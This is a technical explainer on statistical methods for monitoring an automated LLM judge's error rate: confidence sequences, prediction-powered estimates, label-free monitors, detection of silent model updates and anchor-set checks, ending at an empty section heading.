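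One choice of stakes makes the calculation easy. After S errors in t audits, the bettor predicts that the next audit will be an error with probability (S + 1)/(t + 2). In each game she places the best stake for that prediction, and bets on a correct verdict if her prediction is below m. The product of all her multipliers then simplifies to

wealth against m = 1 / [(t + 1) × P(S errors in t audits, if the rate is m)]

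where P is the ordinary binomial probability. The 95% confidence sequence therefore consists of every m for which this probability is above 0.05/(t + 1), which a spreadsheet can compute.

### When the error rate moves

The betting sequence assumes that all audits have the same mean. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that the game against m is fair for every permitted choice of stakes only if each audit has mean m given the earlier ones. If the judge's error rate changes from 4% to 8%, no single m describes it. The obvious substitute is the running error rate, which is the average over all audits since monitoring began.

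A bet can go wrong as a test of that average if the stakes change, because the bad weeks can then get more weight than the good ones. Suppose that the bettor stakes nothing during the 2,000 audits with a 4% error rate and happens to start betting when the rate jumps to 8%. She reaches 20 dollars after about 370 more audits, when the running error rate is only 4.6%. She can reject the claim that each audit had at most a 5% chance of an error, but not the claim that the running error rate is at most 5%, which is still true.

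Howard and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing each audit with its own mean. Let Sₜ be the sum of (Xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the judge's error rate at audit i. Nobody can observe the μᵢ, but their sum is t times the running error rate. In place of the bettor's wealth, the method uses

exp(λSₜ − ψ(λ)Vₜ), with ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ

Here λ lies between 0 and 1, and Vₜ is the sum of the squared differences between each audit result and a forecast made before that audit, such as the average of the earlier results. The penalty ψ(λ)Vₜ is large enough to keep the process from growing in expectation, whatever the distribution of the scores.

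Ville's inequality then applies as before. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the process depends on the individual error rates only through their sum. The inequality therefore limits the running error rate however the judge's rate has changed. Averaging the process over many values of λ, as in the method of mixtures, gives a boundary u(Vₜ). The lower limit for the running error rate is the audited error rate minus u(Vₜ)/t. This is called an empirical-Bernstein bound because it estimates the variance from the data.

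Better forecasts reduce V and narrow the interval. They may use anything the team knows before the audit, such as the task type. The gain is small when errors are rare. In the example where the judge errs on 2% of short tasks and 12% of long ones, forecasting each type separately would reduce V by only about 4%.

### The price in width

The table compares 95% intervals for an audited error rate of 4%. The ordinary interval is the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The betting interval uses the binomial rule above. The last two rows use the empirical-Bernstein method, one with a closed formula that Howard and colleagues give as an example and the other with their mixture boundary, tuned to be tightest near 2,000 audits.

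| Method | 8 errors in 200 audits | 80 errors in 2,000 audits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval, valid for one look | 1.3% to 6.7% | 3.1% to 4.9% |
| Betting confidence sequence | 0.8% to 10.9% | 2.5% to 5.9% |
| Empirical-Bernstein, closed formula | 0% to 17% | 1.3% to 6.7% |
| Empirical-Bernstein, tuned mixture | 0% to 10.6% | 2.5% to 5.5% |

The betting sequence is about twice as wide as the ordinary interval at both sample sizes. Similarly, Howard and colleagues report that one of their boundaries stays within a factor of two of the ordinary interval as the sample grows by five orders of magnitude. Since an interval's width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of audits, a team using the betting sequence needs about four times as many audits to match the ordinary interval's precision.

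The closed formula does much worse. After 2,000 audits it gives the same interval as the ordinary method after 200. Its fixed terms are negligible in a large sample of highly variable scores, but here they dominate because errors are rare. With a forecast of 4%, a correct verdict adds only 0.0016 to V and an error adds 0.92, so V is roughly the number of errors. After 2,000 audits it is only about 77. Howard and colleagues advise against this kind of boundary unless a closed form is vital, and they provide software for the mixtures.

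Tuning also has to take V into account. A boundary that is tight at one sample size is looser at others. One tuned for a V of 500 would be tightest after about 13,000 of the team's audits, more than a year's work. Tuning for too early a point does fairly little harm, however. Howard and colleagues calculate that, for one common boundary, the interval at a hundred times the chosen point is only about a fifth wider than if the boundary had been tuned for that later point.

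Older distribution-free bounds are wide partly because they allow for the largest possible variance. Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 gives a margin of ±9.6 percentage points at 200 audits, even if the error rate is checked only once. *Confidence Horizons* describes a narrower alternative for large samples, asymptotic confidence sequences, which extend the reasoning behind the ordinary confidence interval to repeated checking. Their guarantee is approximate, and eight errors are a weak basis for a large-sample approximation.

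### An alarm against an estimated baseline

The bets above test a fixed limit of 5%. Many teams instead want to know whether the judge has become worse than it was, and they know its earlier error rate only from a sample. Podkopaev and Ramdas developed their monitor for this case. It has four steps:

1. Collect labelled results from the initial period and compute an upper confidence bound U on the baseline error rate. This happens once, so a bound for a single look is enough.
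2. Choose a tolerance, the increase that should not trigger an alarm.
3. After each audit or batch, update a lower bound L on the deployed error rate, taken from a confidence sequence.
4. Raise an alarm when L exceeds U plus the tolerance.

A false alarm can occur only if the upper bound U is below the true baseline or the lower bound L ever exceeds the true deployed rate. If each has a probability of at most 2.5%, the lifetime false-alarm probability is at most 5%. With the empirical-Bernstein bound for L, the guarantee covers the running error rate, and the judge's error rate may drift in any way. A relative version raises an alarm only when L exceeds U times a factor such as 1.1. If the team compares L with a fixed limit instead, it can skip the baseline bound and allot the whole 5% to L.

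Having to estimate the baseline makes a rise in the error rate slower to detect. Suppose the team finds 80 errors in 2,000 baseline audits and tolerates an increase of one percentage point. U is about 4.9%, so L has to exceed 5.9%. A bettor against 5.9% must also reach 40 dollars instead of 20, because half of the false-alarm budget is used for the baseline. Even if she starts at the change point with the best stake, she needs about 1,000 audits to detect a rise to 8%, compared with 370 for the fixed limit of 5%. With only 200 baseline audits, L would have to exceed 7.7%, and detecting a rise to 8% would take years.

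### Experiments and later uses

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the monitor in 2021 and 2022 on simulated data and small image classifiers. In the main simulation, a classifier sorted examples into two overlapping groups, and the proportions of the groups changed after deployment. The upper bound on the baseline error rate used 1,000 labelled examples and was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured rate. With a tolerance of five percentage points, an alarm required a lower bound on the new error rate about 7.5 percentage points above the measured baseline. They ran 250 repetitions for each of 20 group proportions, with up to 2,000 new examples per repetition. The betting bounds detected harmful changes most often and with the fewest examples, ahead of a closed-form empirical-Bernstein bound and a Hoeffding-type bound.

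In another comparison, the betting bound was tighter than the mixture empirical-Bernstein bound only for small samples. This is useful for audits because the mixture bound is also the one that remains valid when the error rate changes. When the group proportions changed in a step after every 200 points, the mixture bound was the only valid one of those tested, and the monitor consistently detected the harmful increase.

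The first image experiment used MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits with artificial distortions. A small neural network trained on clean digits received batches of 50 images, and the monitor tested for a rise of ten points in its error rate. Over 50 runs per condition, clean digits caused no alarms. Shifting the digit within the image consistently caused alarms, while motion blur and an added zigzag line did not, though the shift is arguably the mildest of the three distortions to the human eye. The finding held when Podkopaev and Ramdas trained five networks and repeated the test in 25 random orders of the data.

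The second experiment used CIFAR-10-C, a set of distorted photographs of everyday objects and animals. The model returned a set of possible labels designed to miss the right one no more than 10% of the time. The baseline bound again used 1,000 images, and the tolerance was five points. Only the densest of three levels of artificial fog consistently led to an alarm. These experiments suggest that the monitor can separate harmful changes from harmless ones when labels are plentiful. An increase of one point from a baseline of 4% is much harder to detect.

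Podkopaev and Ramdas also ran tests for any departure from a stable stream. Across 50 simulated runs per condition, these tests responded similarly to a slow drift that hardly affected accuracy and to one that damaged it. They often missed a harmful change that was present from the start, because the data were stable from then on. A monitor that compares the error rate with a baseline can detect such a change.

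Later researchers have extended the monitor to deployed models without labels and to models that keep adapting after release. Zhang and colleagues applied the original version to a language model as a comparison for their own method. A small Qwen model answered multiple-choice and similar questions, and the monitor received one correctly labelled answer at each step. From step 200, the model was given only questions that a larger model had failed. The running error rate passed its limit at step 280, and the monitor raised an alarm at about step 530, about 330 labelled answers after the harder questions began. By default, Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, with 20% for the lower bound and 5% for the baseline, so a team that wanted a 5% lifetime guarantee would have had to wait longer for the alarm.

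## Stretching human audits with a second automatic judge

A monitor that uses only expert labels is slow because audits are expensive and most find no error. In a normal week, the team's 200 audits find about eight errors, while thousands of other verdicts go unchecked. A second model can grade all of those tasks cheaply. Whenever its verdict differs from the judge's, the team records a predicted error.

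The second model also makes mistakes, so its rate of disagreement with the judge can be far from the judge's true error rate. Human audits are used to estimate the difference. In 2023, A. N. Angelopoulos and colleagues published prediction-powered inference, a method that can combine the audits with the second model's judgments.

### The prediction-powered estimate

Let Y be the audit result (1 for an error), and let f be 1 if the second model predicts an error and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

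(average of f over the unaudited tasks) + (average of Y − f over the audited tasks)

The first average uses the large sample, and the second corrects for the second model's mistakes. Suppose that in one week the second model flags 900 of 10,000 unaudited tasks, or 9%, when the judge's true error rate is 4%. The experts overturn nine of the judge's verdicts on the 200 audited tasks. The second model flags seven of those nine, and also 12 verdicts that the experts uphold. Y − f is therefore +1 for the two errors it misses, −1 for the 12 false flags and 0 for the rest. The average correction is −10/200, or −5 percentage points, so the estimate is 9% − 5% = 4%.

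The audits alone would have given 4.5%. They happened to include a slightly higher share of flagged tasks than the rest of the week's work, 9.5% against 9%, so the formula subtracts half a percentage point. The estimate won't always match the true rate this closely, but if the team picks audits at random, it is right on average however bad the second model is. The expected flag rate is then the same among audited and unaudited tasks, so the two averages of f cancel in expectation and only the average of Y remains.

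### When the predictions help

Removing the bias does not guarantee a more precise estimate. A weight η controls how much the estimate relies on the second model:

audited error rate + η × (flag rate among unaudited tasks − flag rate among audited tasks)

With η at 1 this is the estimate above, and with η at 0 it is the audited error rate. For n audited and N unaudited tasks, its variance is

[Var(Y) − 2η · Cov(Y, f) + η² · (1 + n/N) · Var(f)] / n

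The covariance term reduces the variance if the second model tends to flag real errors. The last term is the noise that its flags add.

Suppose the second model flags 75% of the judge's errors and 6.25% of its correct verdicts, roughly as in the week above. Then Var(Y) is 0.038, Var(f) is 0.082 and the covariance is 0.026. With η at 1, the variance is 80% higher than with audits alone. The judge's errors are so rare that two thirds of the flags are false, and the false flags add more noise than the true ones remove.

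The best weight is Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(f)], here 0.32. It cuts the variance by 22% compared with audits alone, so 200 audits give the precision of about 255. If the second model wrongly flagged only 1% of correct verdicts, the best weight would be 0.73 and the 200 audits would give the precision of nearly 440. When unaudited tasks far outnumber audited ones, the best weight removes a share of the variance equal to the squared correlation between predicted and actual errors.

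If a second model's flags are unrelated to the judge's errors, their covariance is zero. The best weight is then also zero, and the team has to rely on its audits alone. This can happen even with a capable second model if it makes the same mistakes as the judge, because it won't flag the verdicts they both get wrong. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that different language models often make highly correlated errors. Before paying for a second model, a team should therefore use past audits to check whether its flags correlate with the judge's errors.

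### From estimate to monitor

Zhang and colleagues turn this estimate into prediction-powered risk monitoring. The alarm rule is the one that Podkopaev and Ramdas use for labelled data. The monitor works as follows:

1. In the initial period, compute an upper bound U on the baseline error rate from audits and predictions together.
2. In each later round, draw a fresh random set of tasks for audit and run the second model on both the audited and the unaudited tasks.
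3. Set the weight η from earlier rounds only. Zhang and colleagues use the last 60 rounds to estimate the covariance and variance in the formula for the best weight.
4. Compute the round's prediction-powered estimate and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1.
5. Update the running average of these estimates and its lower bound L, using the mixture empirical-Bernstein confidence sequence.
6. Raise an alarm when L exceeds U plus the tolerance.

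The lifetime false-alarm guarantee also still holds, without any assumption about the second model's accuracy. The weight has to come from earlier rounds because the two averages of f cancel only if the weight does not depend on the data it multiplies. If the team chose the weight after seeing the round's results, they could pick whichever one gave the most alarming estimate.

The rescaling in step 4 has the drawback of shrinking the gap between the error rate and its limit. A single audit gives a 0 or a 1, but the prediction-powered estimate can be anywhere from −η to 1 + η. The confidence sequence requires values between 0 and 1, so the monitor divides the whole range by 1 + 2η. Zhang and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the delay when the higher error rate is present from the start. The table applies it to a judge with an 8% error rate and a fixed limit of 5%, with a 5% false-alarm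 budget and 50 unaudited tasks per audit. Each row uses the weight with the lowest variance and the best stake.

| Second model | Variance, relative to audits alone | Audits until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 620 |
| Flags 75% of errors and 6.25% of correct verdicts | 67% | 570 |
| Flags 75% of errors and 1% of correct verdicts | 39% | 510 |

Without the rescaling, the last two delays would be about 460 and 315 audits. Even a good second model therefore saves the team only about half a week here, although it cuts the variance by more than half. A somewhat lower weight would do slightly better because it narrows the range.

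The size of a round matters more than the quality of the second model. The confidence sequence treats each round as one observation, and at a 5% error level its lower bound is always at least 3/t below the running average after t rounds. With weekly rounds, the monitor would take at least 100 weeks to raise an alarm about a judge with an 8% error rate, however precise the weekly estimates were. With one audit per round, the minimum is 100 audits. GLIDE's monitor also counts each batch as one observation, so its users should keep batches small. Zhang and colleagues use one labelled item and 15 unlabelled ones per round.

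### The language-model experiment

In the question-answering test with the small Qwen model, the running error rate passed its limit at round 280. The monitor that used only labels raised an alarm at about round 530, and the prediction-powered monitor raised one at about round 500. With the same single labelled answer per round, the prediction-powered monitor shortened the delay by 12%, from about 250 rounds to about 220.

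The gain depended on the second model. Zhang and colleagues tried five, and the table gives the average round in which the alarm went off, both with the weight fixed at 1 and with the weight learned from earlier rounds.

| Second model | Fixed weight | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
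| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With the smallest model and a fixed weight, the monitor was hardly faster than with labels alone. With GPT-4.1 and a learned weight, the delay after round 280 was 170 rounds, about a third shorter than with labels alone. In a separate image test with a deliberately inaccurate second model, the learned weight performed about as well as labels alone, while the fixed weight could do worse.

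Zhang and colleagues also ran repeated streams without a harmful change, and the share that had raised an alarm by any round stayed below the 15% target. In their experiment, the second models graded a system that answered questions, whereas the team is monitoring a judge. That system's error rate was also far above 4%, so the percentage savings may not carry over.

The monitored model's own confidence in its answers can sometimes replace a second model's predictions. When Zhang and colleagues used it this way in another image test, the alarm came at about step 760 instead of 790. A judge that gives a probability with each verdict could provide similar predictions with almost no extra computation, if it is less confident when it is wrong.

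### If the second model changes

One objection is that the second model may also change, so the team could be using one changing model to check another.

The estimate stays valid if each round has its own audits. Suppose an update makes the second model stricter, so that it flags 15% of tasks instead of 9%, while the judge's error rate stays at 4%. The second model should also flag about 15% of the newly audited tasks, so the correction changes from −5 to about −11 points and the estimate stays near 4%. The learned weight will be out of date for a while, which makes the estimate less precise, but any weight set in advance leaves it unbiased.

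The method fails if the team reuses an old correction. Using the −5 points measured before the update, the team would get 15% − 5% = 10% and raise a false alarm. It is more dangerous if the second model becomes more lenient just as the judge's error rate rises to 8%. The second model's flag rate may then stay at 9%, so the old correction would still give 4% and the team would miss the rise. An old correction can also fail when neither model has changed, if the task mix shifts towards tasks on which the second model raises more false flags.

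A correction reused from thousands of past audits has much less noise than one estimated from this week's 200, but that precision helps little if the second model's bias has since changed. The same version of the second model must also score the audited and unaudited tasks within a round, because the two averages of f no longer cancel if the model is updated in between.

GLIDE's simulation shows that the monitor tolerates a large bias that stays constant. In streams with a true error rate of 30%, the second model's predictions averaged 35%, which was the alarm threshold. Each batch had 160 tasks, 40 of them with human labels, and the correlation between predictions and labels was 0.85. When the error rate didn't change, the prediction-powered monitor's false-alarm rate stayed near zero. When the error rate jumped by 12.5 to 22.5 points, the monitor detected the change more often and sooner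 than one that used only human labels. The bias was five points throughout, so only the proof supports the monitor's validity when the second model changes.

### Monitoring without labels

Some teams can't get timely labels after deployment. In credit scoring, for example, the true outcome may take years to appear. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, propose a monitor for such cases. They train an error estimator, a model that predicts the size of the main model's error on each item, and flag items whose predicted error exceeds a threshold set with labelled data from the initial period. After deployment, the monitor tracks only the share of items flagged.

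If a judge's verdicts are either right or wrong, its true error rate is at least the share of tasks that are both flagged and wrong. That share is the flag rate minus the rate of false flags. The monitor cannot measure false flags after deployment, so it uses their rate from the initial period instead.

With the less accurate second model above, the initial flag rate is 9%, with 3 points from real errors and 6 from false flags. If the judge's error rate rises to 8%, the flag rate becomes 11.75%. The monitor's lower bound on the error rate is then 11.75% − 6% = 5.75%, only slightly above the 5% limit. Amoukou and colleagues offer a more sensitive test that compares the inferred share of flagged errors with its initial value, here 5.75% against 3%. This test can miss a rise in errors that the second model does not flag.

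Both tests assume that the running share of false flags never exceeds its initial level, which is a one-sided form of the old correction. If the error estimator's false flags rise from 6% to 9% of tasks, the total flag rate rises to 12% and the monitor's lower bound on the error rate becomes 6%, even though the judge still errs on only 4% of tasks.

Amoukou and colleagues checked the assumption in their experiments, where they had the labels. It held in about half the cases, and in the others the violation was small, often less than one percentage point. A violation of that size is a minor problem for their tests, but it could use up the team's whole margin, because only one point separates its baseline from its limit.

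The experiments made models perform badly on some groups by removing 80% of the matching training data, or a whole category, and then gradually brought those groups back. The error estimators were weak, explaining only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors. Across four datasets, the monitor still caught 83% of the harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error caught 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. A change counted as harmful if the same monitor would have detected it with true labels, so these figures measure what is lost by predicting the errors.

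A test on US census data was harder. The group trained a model on each state's 2014 data and applied it to other states and later years. The monitor caught 48% of the harmful changes, and about 2% of its alarms were false. The version that tracked the average caught 1% of the changes. Zhang and colleagues ran a later label-free method in their image test with gradually increasing noise. The true error rate passed its limit at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, but the label-free method never did.

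Zhang and colleagues also describe a hybrid for teams that get labels only every few rounds. It uses the prediction-powered estimate when labels arrive and a label-free bound in between, so it still relies on the label-free assumption in rounds without audits. Auditing a few items in every round avoids that assumption, which is one reason to spread the team's 200 audits over the week.

### Choosing which tasks to audit

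The methods so far audit every task with equal probability. Gao and colleagues instead use the cheap models to decide which tasks most need an expert. Several models score each task as it arrives. The procedure then sets the task's audit probability and randomly selects it for human labeling with that probability. Weighting by the inverse of that probability keeps the estimate unbiased, and a minimum probability prevents any task from counting too heavily.

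The best audit probability is provably proportional to the standard deviation of the human label, given the models' scores. In the example where the judge errs on 2% of short tasks and 12% of long ones, the standard deviations are 0.14 and 0.32, so the team should audit a long task about 2.3 times as often as a short one. Compared with auditing both kinds equally often, this removes about 15% of the variance that comes from auditing only some of the tasks.

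Disagreement among the cheap models is a poor guide to which tasks to audit. In simulation, auditing the tasks they disagreed on most did much worse than auditing at random, while the learned rule needed 10% fewer labels than random auditing for the same precision. The models may disagree about a task even when people's verdicts on it are predictable, and then an expert's label adds little.

The procedure also learns how to combine the models' scores with the audits, then applies a betting method to the result to obtain a confidence sequence for the average human label. The coverage guarantee holds even if the models are inaccurate. In simulations, the sequences kept their coverage when all the models had the same bias, when their errors had a correlation of about 0.82, and when they all failed on the same 8% of items.

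One of the real-data tests is close to the team's problem. Gao and colleagues estimated how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with human preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, using scores from three cheaper models. The true agreement rate was about 62%. Their method needed about 870 human labels to narrow the interval to a width of ten points, 21% fewer than the 1,100 needed by the best competing method. On a set of political news articles, it needed 15% fewer labels for the same width.

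*CELEUS* (2026) applies a similar correction to a fixed pool of test items and reports that using small models' predictions makes evaluation 10–23% more efficient. The saving is modest in both cases, partly because a model's guess about a single item is often wrong.

Gao and colleagues assume that all items come from one unchanging population, and they leave drift to future work. Their confidence sequence therefore does not work as an alarm for a judge whose error rate changes, but it suits the initial period, when the team needs a narrow bound on the baseline from few audits. The averages in their real-data tests were between 52% and 62%, and the narrowest interval was about four points wide. A 4% baseline needs a much narrower interval, and they did not test rates that low.

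## Detecting a change in the judge itself

The audited error rate on live work depends on both the judge and the work, so a change in the work can hide a change in the judge. In the earlier example, an update doubles the judge's error rate, to 4% on short tasks and 24% on long ones. If customers stop sending long tasks in the same month, the audited error rate stays at 4% and no monitor on the audit stream raises an alarm, although the judge now makes twice as many errors on the same work. The audited rate jumps only when the long tasks return.

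A team can measure the judge alone by giving it tasks for which experts have already decided the correct verdict. This requires no new labels, so the speed of the check depends on the number of judge calls, which cost little compared with expert time.

### Announced updates

Many providers let customers request a fixed version of a model instead of the newest one. This practice, called version pinning, lets the team decide when its judge changes. The judge's instructions need version numbers too. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* reports an extreme case in which ChatGPT graded the same eight stored outputs under three versions of the judge, and the average scores were 0, 8 and 10 out of 10. Eight outputs are too few to show how common such jumps are, but the paper recommends pinning both the model and the prompt and never pooling scores from different judge versions,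 which is easy to follow.

Before switching judges, the team can run the old and new judges on the same audited tasks. If verdicts are pass or fail, each past audit gives the right verdict for its task, so the team can score the new judge on all 2,000 audits from its first ten weeks. Suppose the old judge made 80 errors on them and the new one makes 100, because it corrects 20 of the old errors and adds 40 of its own. The judges disagree on 60 tasks. If they were equally good, each would be wrong on about 30 of the 60, and there would be less than a 1% chance of the new judge being wrong on 40 or more. This comparison is called McNemar's test. If the 80 and 100 errors came from two separate samples of 2,000 tasks, a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, because one sample might contain harder tasks.

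The team can also run both judges on live work and send experts only the tasks on which they disagree. When two pass-or-fail verdicts differ, exactly one is right, and when they agree, the task adds nothing to the difference in error rates. Suppose the judges disagree on 300 of a week's 10,000 tasks. Experts re-check 200 of the 300 and find the new judge wrong on 133 and the old judge wrong on the other 67. The new judge's error rate is then higher by about 3% × (133 − 67) / 200, or one percentage point, with a standard error of 0.2 points. By comparison, a week of ordinary audits measures a single judge's rate with a standard error of 1.4 points.

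Two things can bias the comparison on past audits. Experts who saw the old judge's verdict before giving their own may have leaned towards it. And if somebody used the audited tasks to improve the new judge's instructions, the new judge will look better on them than on fresh work. This is easy to do by accident. At Netflix, Kong and colleagues add each week's human-rated sample to the data they use to tune the judge, so they measure the tuned judge on a separate held-out set. They also have a person review any new instructions before release, and they keep the old ones in case they need to go back to them.

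After a switch, the team needs a new baseline, because the old one describes a different judge. It should also restart the monitor's running sum or wealth, which contains evidence about the old judge. The 2,000 re-scored tasks give a provisional baseline on the first day, and fresh audits can then replace it. The tolerated error rate should stay the same. If the team allowed one percentage point above each new baseline, five updates could raise the judge's error rate from 4% to 9% without an alarm. Each restart also adds a new chance of a false alarm, so a 5% lifetime guarantee covers only one version of the judge.

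### Silent updates

Pinning a model version works only if the provider keeps that version unchanged. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested this from outside in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* by monitoring 189 endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve particular models) from ten providers for more than four months.

The method uses the probabilities that a language model computes for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) before it writes one. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. Chauvin and colleagues sent each endpoint the letter "x" every hour, asked for one token in reply, and stored these log probabilities. The values vary a little even when the model is fixed, because servers process requests in changing batches and on different hardware. The researchers therefore averaged each token's log probability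 over 24 hourly samples and compared the averages with those of the adjacent 24 samples.

They flagged a suspected change only if the average difference both exceeded 1.0, meaning the listed probabilities had changed by a factor of about 2.7, and was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. This high threshold is an informal guard against false alarms from repeated testing, with no stated false-alarm rate.

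The search found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of them affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable. The search found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints, but with only 6.9 endpoint-years of observation, that is still compatible with each endpoint changing every two or three years.

Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real updates. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details, though one of them, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly. The best evidence that the method works comes from the laboratory, where the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five open models. Their full test could detect changes as small as a single step of further training.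 Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a test based on 100 algebra questions.

Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. A later method needs only the output text. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) search for short prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. Even with random sampling turned off, the reply to such a prompt varies between runs, and a tiny change in the model breaks the tie. They sent up to five of these prompts a day to each of 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes.

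One of the eight changes has an independent explanation. Together AI had announced in its public changelog that it was redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Only customers who read the changelog would have known they were getting a different model. The endpoints in this test were mostly cheap ones, so the rate of eight changes in 23 days may not apply to the large commercial models that many teams use as judges.

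### What a fingerprint cannot show

Both methods fingerprint the model by recording a few outputs that should stay the same as long as the model does. A team cannot tell from a changed fingerprint whether its judge now makes more errors, fewer errors or the same number. The method is attractive because it is sensitive, but it therefore also responds to changes too small to affect any verdict. In one of the 37 cases, the displayed tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because the provider made a superficial change to how it converts numbers to text. Chauvin and colleagues do not try to separate model updates from changes in hardware or software, since either can affect results.

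An unchanged fingerprint is also weak evidence that the judge hasn't changed. If a colleague edits the judge's instructions, the model still gives its usual reply to "x". Some faults affect only part of the traffic. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. A fault that affects one request in six shifts an average over many requests by only about a sixth as much as it would if it affected them all.

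A fingerprint is therefore most useful as a trigger for rechecking the judge. When it changes, the team can rerun the judge on its labelled tasks that day to see whether the error rate has moved.

### Testing for a change in behaviour

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, test for changes in a behaviour that the user specifies. The old and new models answer the same prompts, and a scoring function gives each answer a number between 0 and 1, such as how toxic it is. A bettor then wagers that the two sets of scores have different distributions. For each prompt, her wealth is multiplied by

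[1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)] / exp(ε)

where φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts which scores are more typical of the old model. The tolerance ε plays the part of the team's margin between 4% and 5%. Dividing by exp(ε) costs the bettor a little on every prompt, so she profits in the long run only if the distributions differ by more than ε. As with the earlier bets, the alarm goes off at 20 dollars.

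Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models, saving ten altered versions of each. With ε at zero, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. It raised an alarm in fewer than 5% of runs comparing an original model with itself. In another experiment, the test compared a model with one that translated much better, and it raised an alarm in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts. The test detects improvements as readily as failures, so an alarm doesn't show whether the model got better or worse.

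Choosing ε is harder than choosing an error rate because the user has to estimate how far apart two acceptable models are. When Richter and colleagues set ε close to the estimated distance, one altered model set off false alarms in 3 of 24 runs at two settings, above the 5% limit. The test also misses isolated changes, such as a hidden response to one rare input.

When a team applies this test to a judge, the choice of score matters most. Verdicts are the easiest score to use because they need no labels, but their distribution can stay the same when the error rate changes. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 2% of tasks and wrongly fails another 2%, and an update raises both figures to 4%. The error rate has doubled, but the share of tasks that pass is the same. Detecting this update requires human labels to identify which verdicts are wrong.

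### The anchor set, step by step

Yitao Li builds a continuous monitor from labelled items in the single-author preprint of June 2026 that supplied the earlier figures on how far an update can shift a judge's scores. Li's setting differs from the team's. A strong judge grades a product's output, nobody audits the judge, and a main monitor raises an alarm when the scores fall. A fall can mean that the product has become worse or that the judge has become stricter. Li separates the two explanations as follows:

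1. Before monitoring starts, set aside a fixed collection of items with human scores between 0 and 1. This is the anchor set. Keep it out of the data used to calibrate the main monitor.
2. Have the judge score every anchor, and record the average gap between its scores and the human ones. The judge does not have to agree with people. If it scores 0.10 higher on average, 0.10 becomes the baseline gap.
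3. During monitoring, pick one anchor at random after every fifth live item and have the current judge score it again. Compute the new gap.
4. Bet on the gaps. For each scoring criterion, one bettor profits if the gaps rise above the baseline and another profits if they fall below it. This is a second e-process, separate from the main monitor's. With five criteria there are ten bettors, and the anchor alarm goes off when any of them turns one dollar into 100. The chance of a false anchor alarm is then at most 10%, however long the monitor runs.
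5. Combine the two monitors into a verdict. If neither has raised an alarm, the verdict is "none". If the anchor alarm comes before the main alarm or within a set number of items after it, the verdict is "judge". If the main alarm has gone off and that number of items passes without an anchor alarm, the verdict is "system".

Li calls the waiting period in the last step the guard window. It is needed because a stricter judge lowers the scores of live items as well as anchors, and the main monitor may raise an alarm first. With a window of 300 items, a main alarm at item 700 and an anchor alarm at item 900 lead to the verdict "judge". If the anchor alarm came at item 1,050, the verdict would be "system", and the team would look for a fault in a healthy product.

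When the judge and the product both change, the rule also returns "judge". Li's reason is that nobody can trust the main alarm once the judge's scores have shifted. The drawback is that a real fall in quality can stay hidden until the team sets a new baseline.

### Why the incoming work cannot move the anchors

An anchor's item and human score are fixed, so its gap can change only if the judge changes. If customers start to send longer or stranger tasks, the main monitor's data change but the anchors do not. Li proves that when only the work changes, the chance of a wrong "judge" verdict is at most the anchor alarm's 10% budget, whatever the guard window. No such limit applies to a wrong "system" verdict after a judge change, because that depends on which alarm goes off first.

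The argument depends on the judge scoring each item by itself. If its prompt includes examples from recent work, or if it grades several items in one request, the incoming work can influence the anchor scores.

Li's average gap can miss an increase in the judge's errors. It is the judge's average score minus the average human score, and because the human average never changes, the gap moves only when the judge's own average does. If a judge starts to make more errors in both directions and they balance out, as in the example with wrong passes and wrong failures, its average stays the same and no alarm goes off. Li's data contain a similar case. After the change of Gemini model, the average correctness score on one dataset moved by less than 0.01, but the old and new judges gave the same score on only 70% of the items.

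The remedy is to record a 1 when the judge's verdict on an anchor differs from the expert's and a 0 when it matches. The anchors then measure errors, and the bet against a fixed rate works as it does on live audits. Suppose the judge errs on 8 of 200 anchors (4%) at the start and on 16 (8%) after an update. A bettor who tests the 4% baseline, using the stake that is best when the true rate is 8%, reaches 20 dollars after about 185 re-scored anchors. At Li's price of 0.16 cents per call for items of about 600 tokens, that costs about 30 cents. Testing live audits against the 5% limit took about 370 audits, nearly two weeks of expert work. The team can test anchors against the baseline itself because it needs no margin for harmless changes in the work.

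The anchors are less useful for measuring the size of the change. With 16 errors in 200 items, the standard error of the judge's new error rate is about 1.9 percentage points, even if the anchors are a fair sample of the live work.

### Li's experiments

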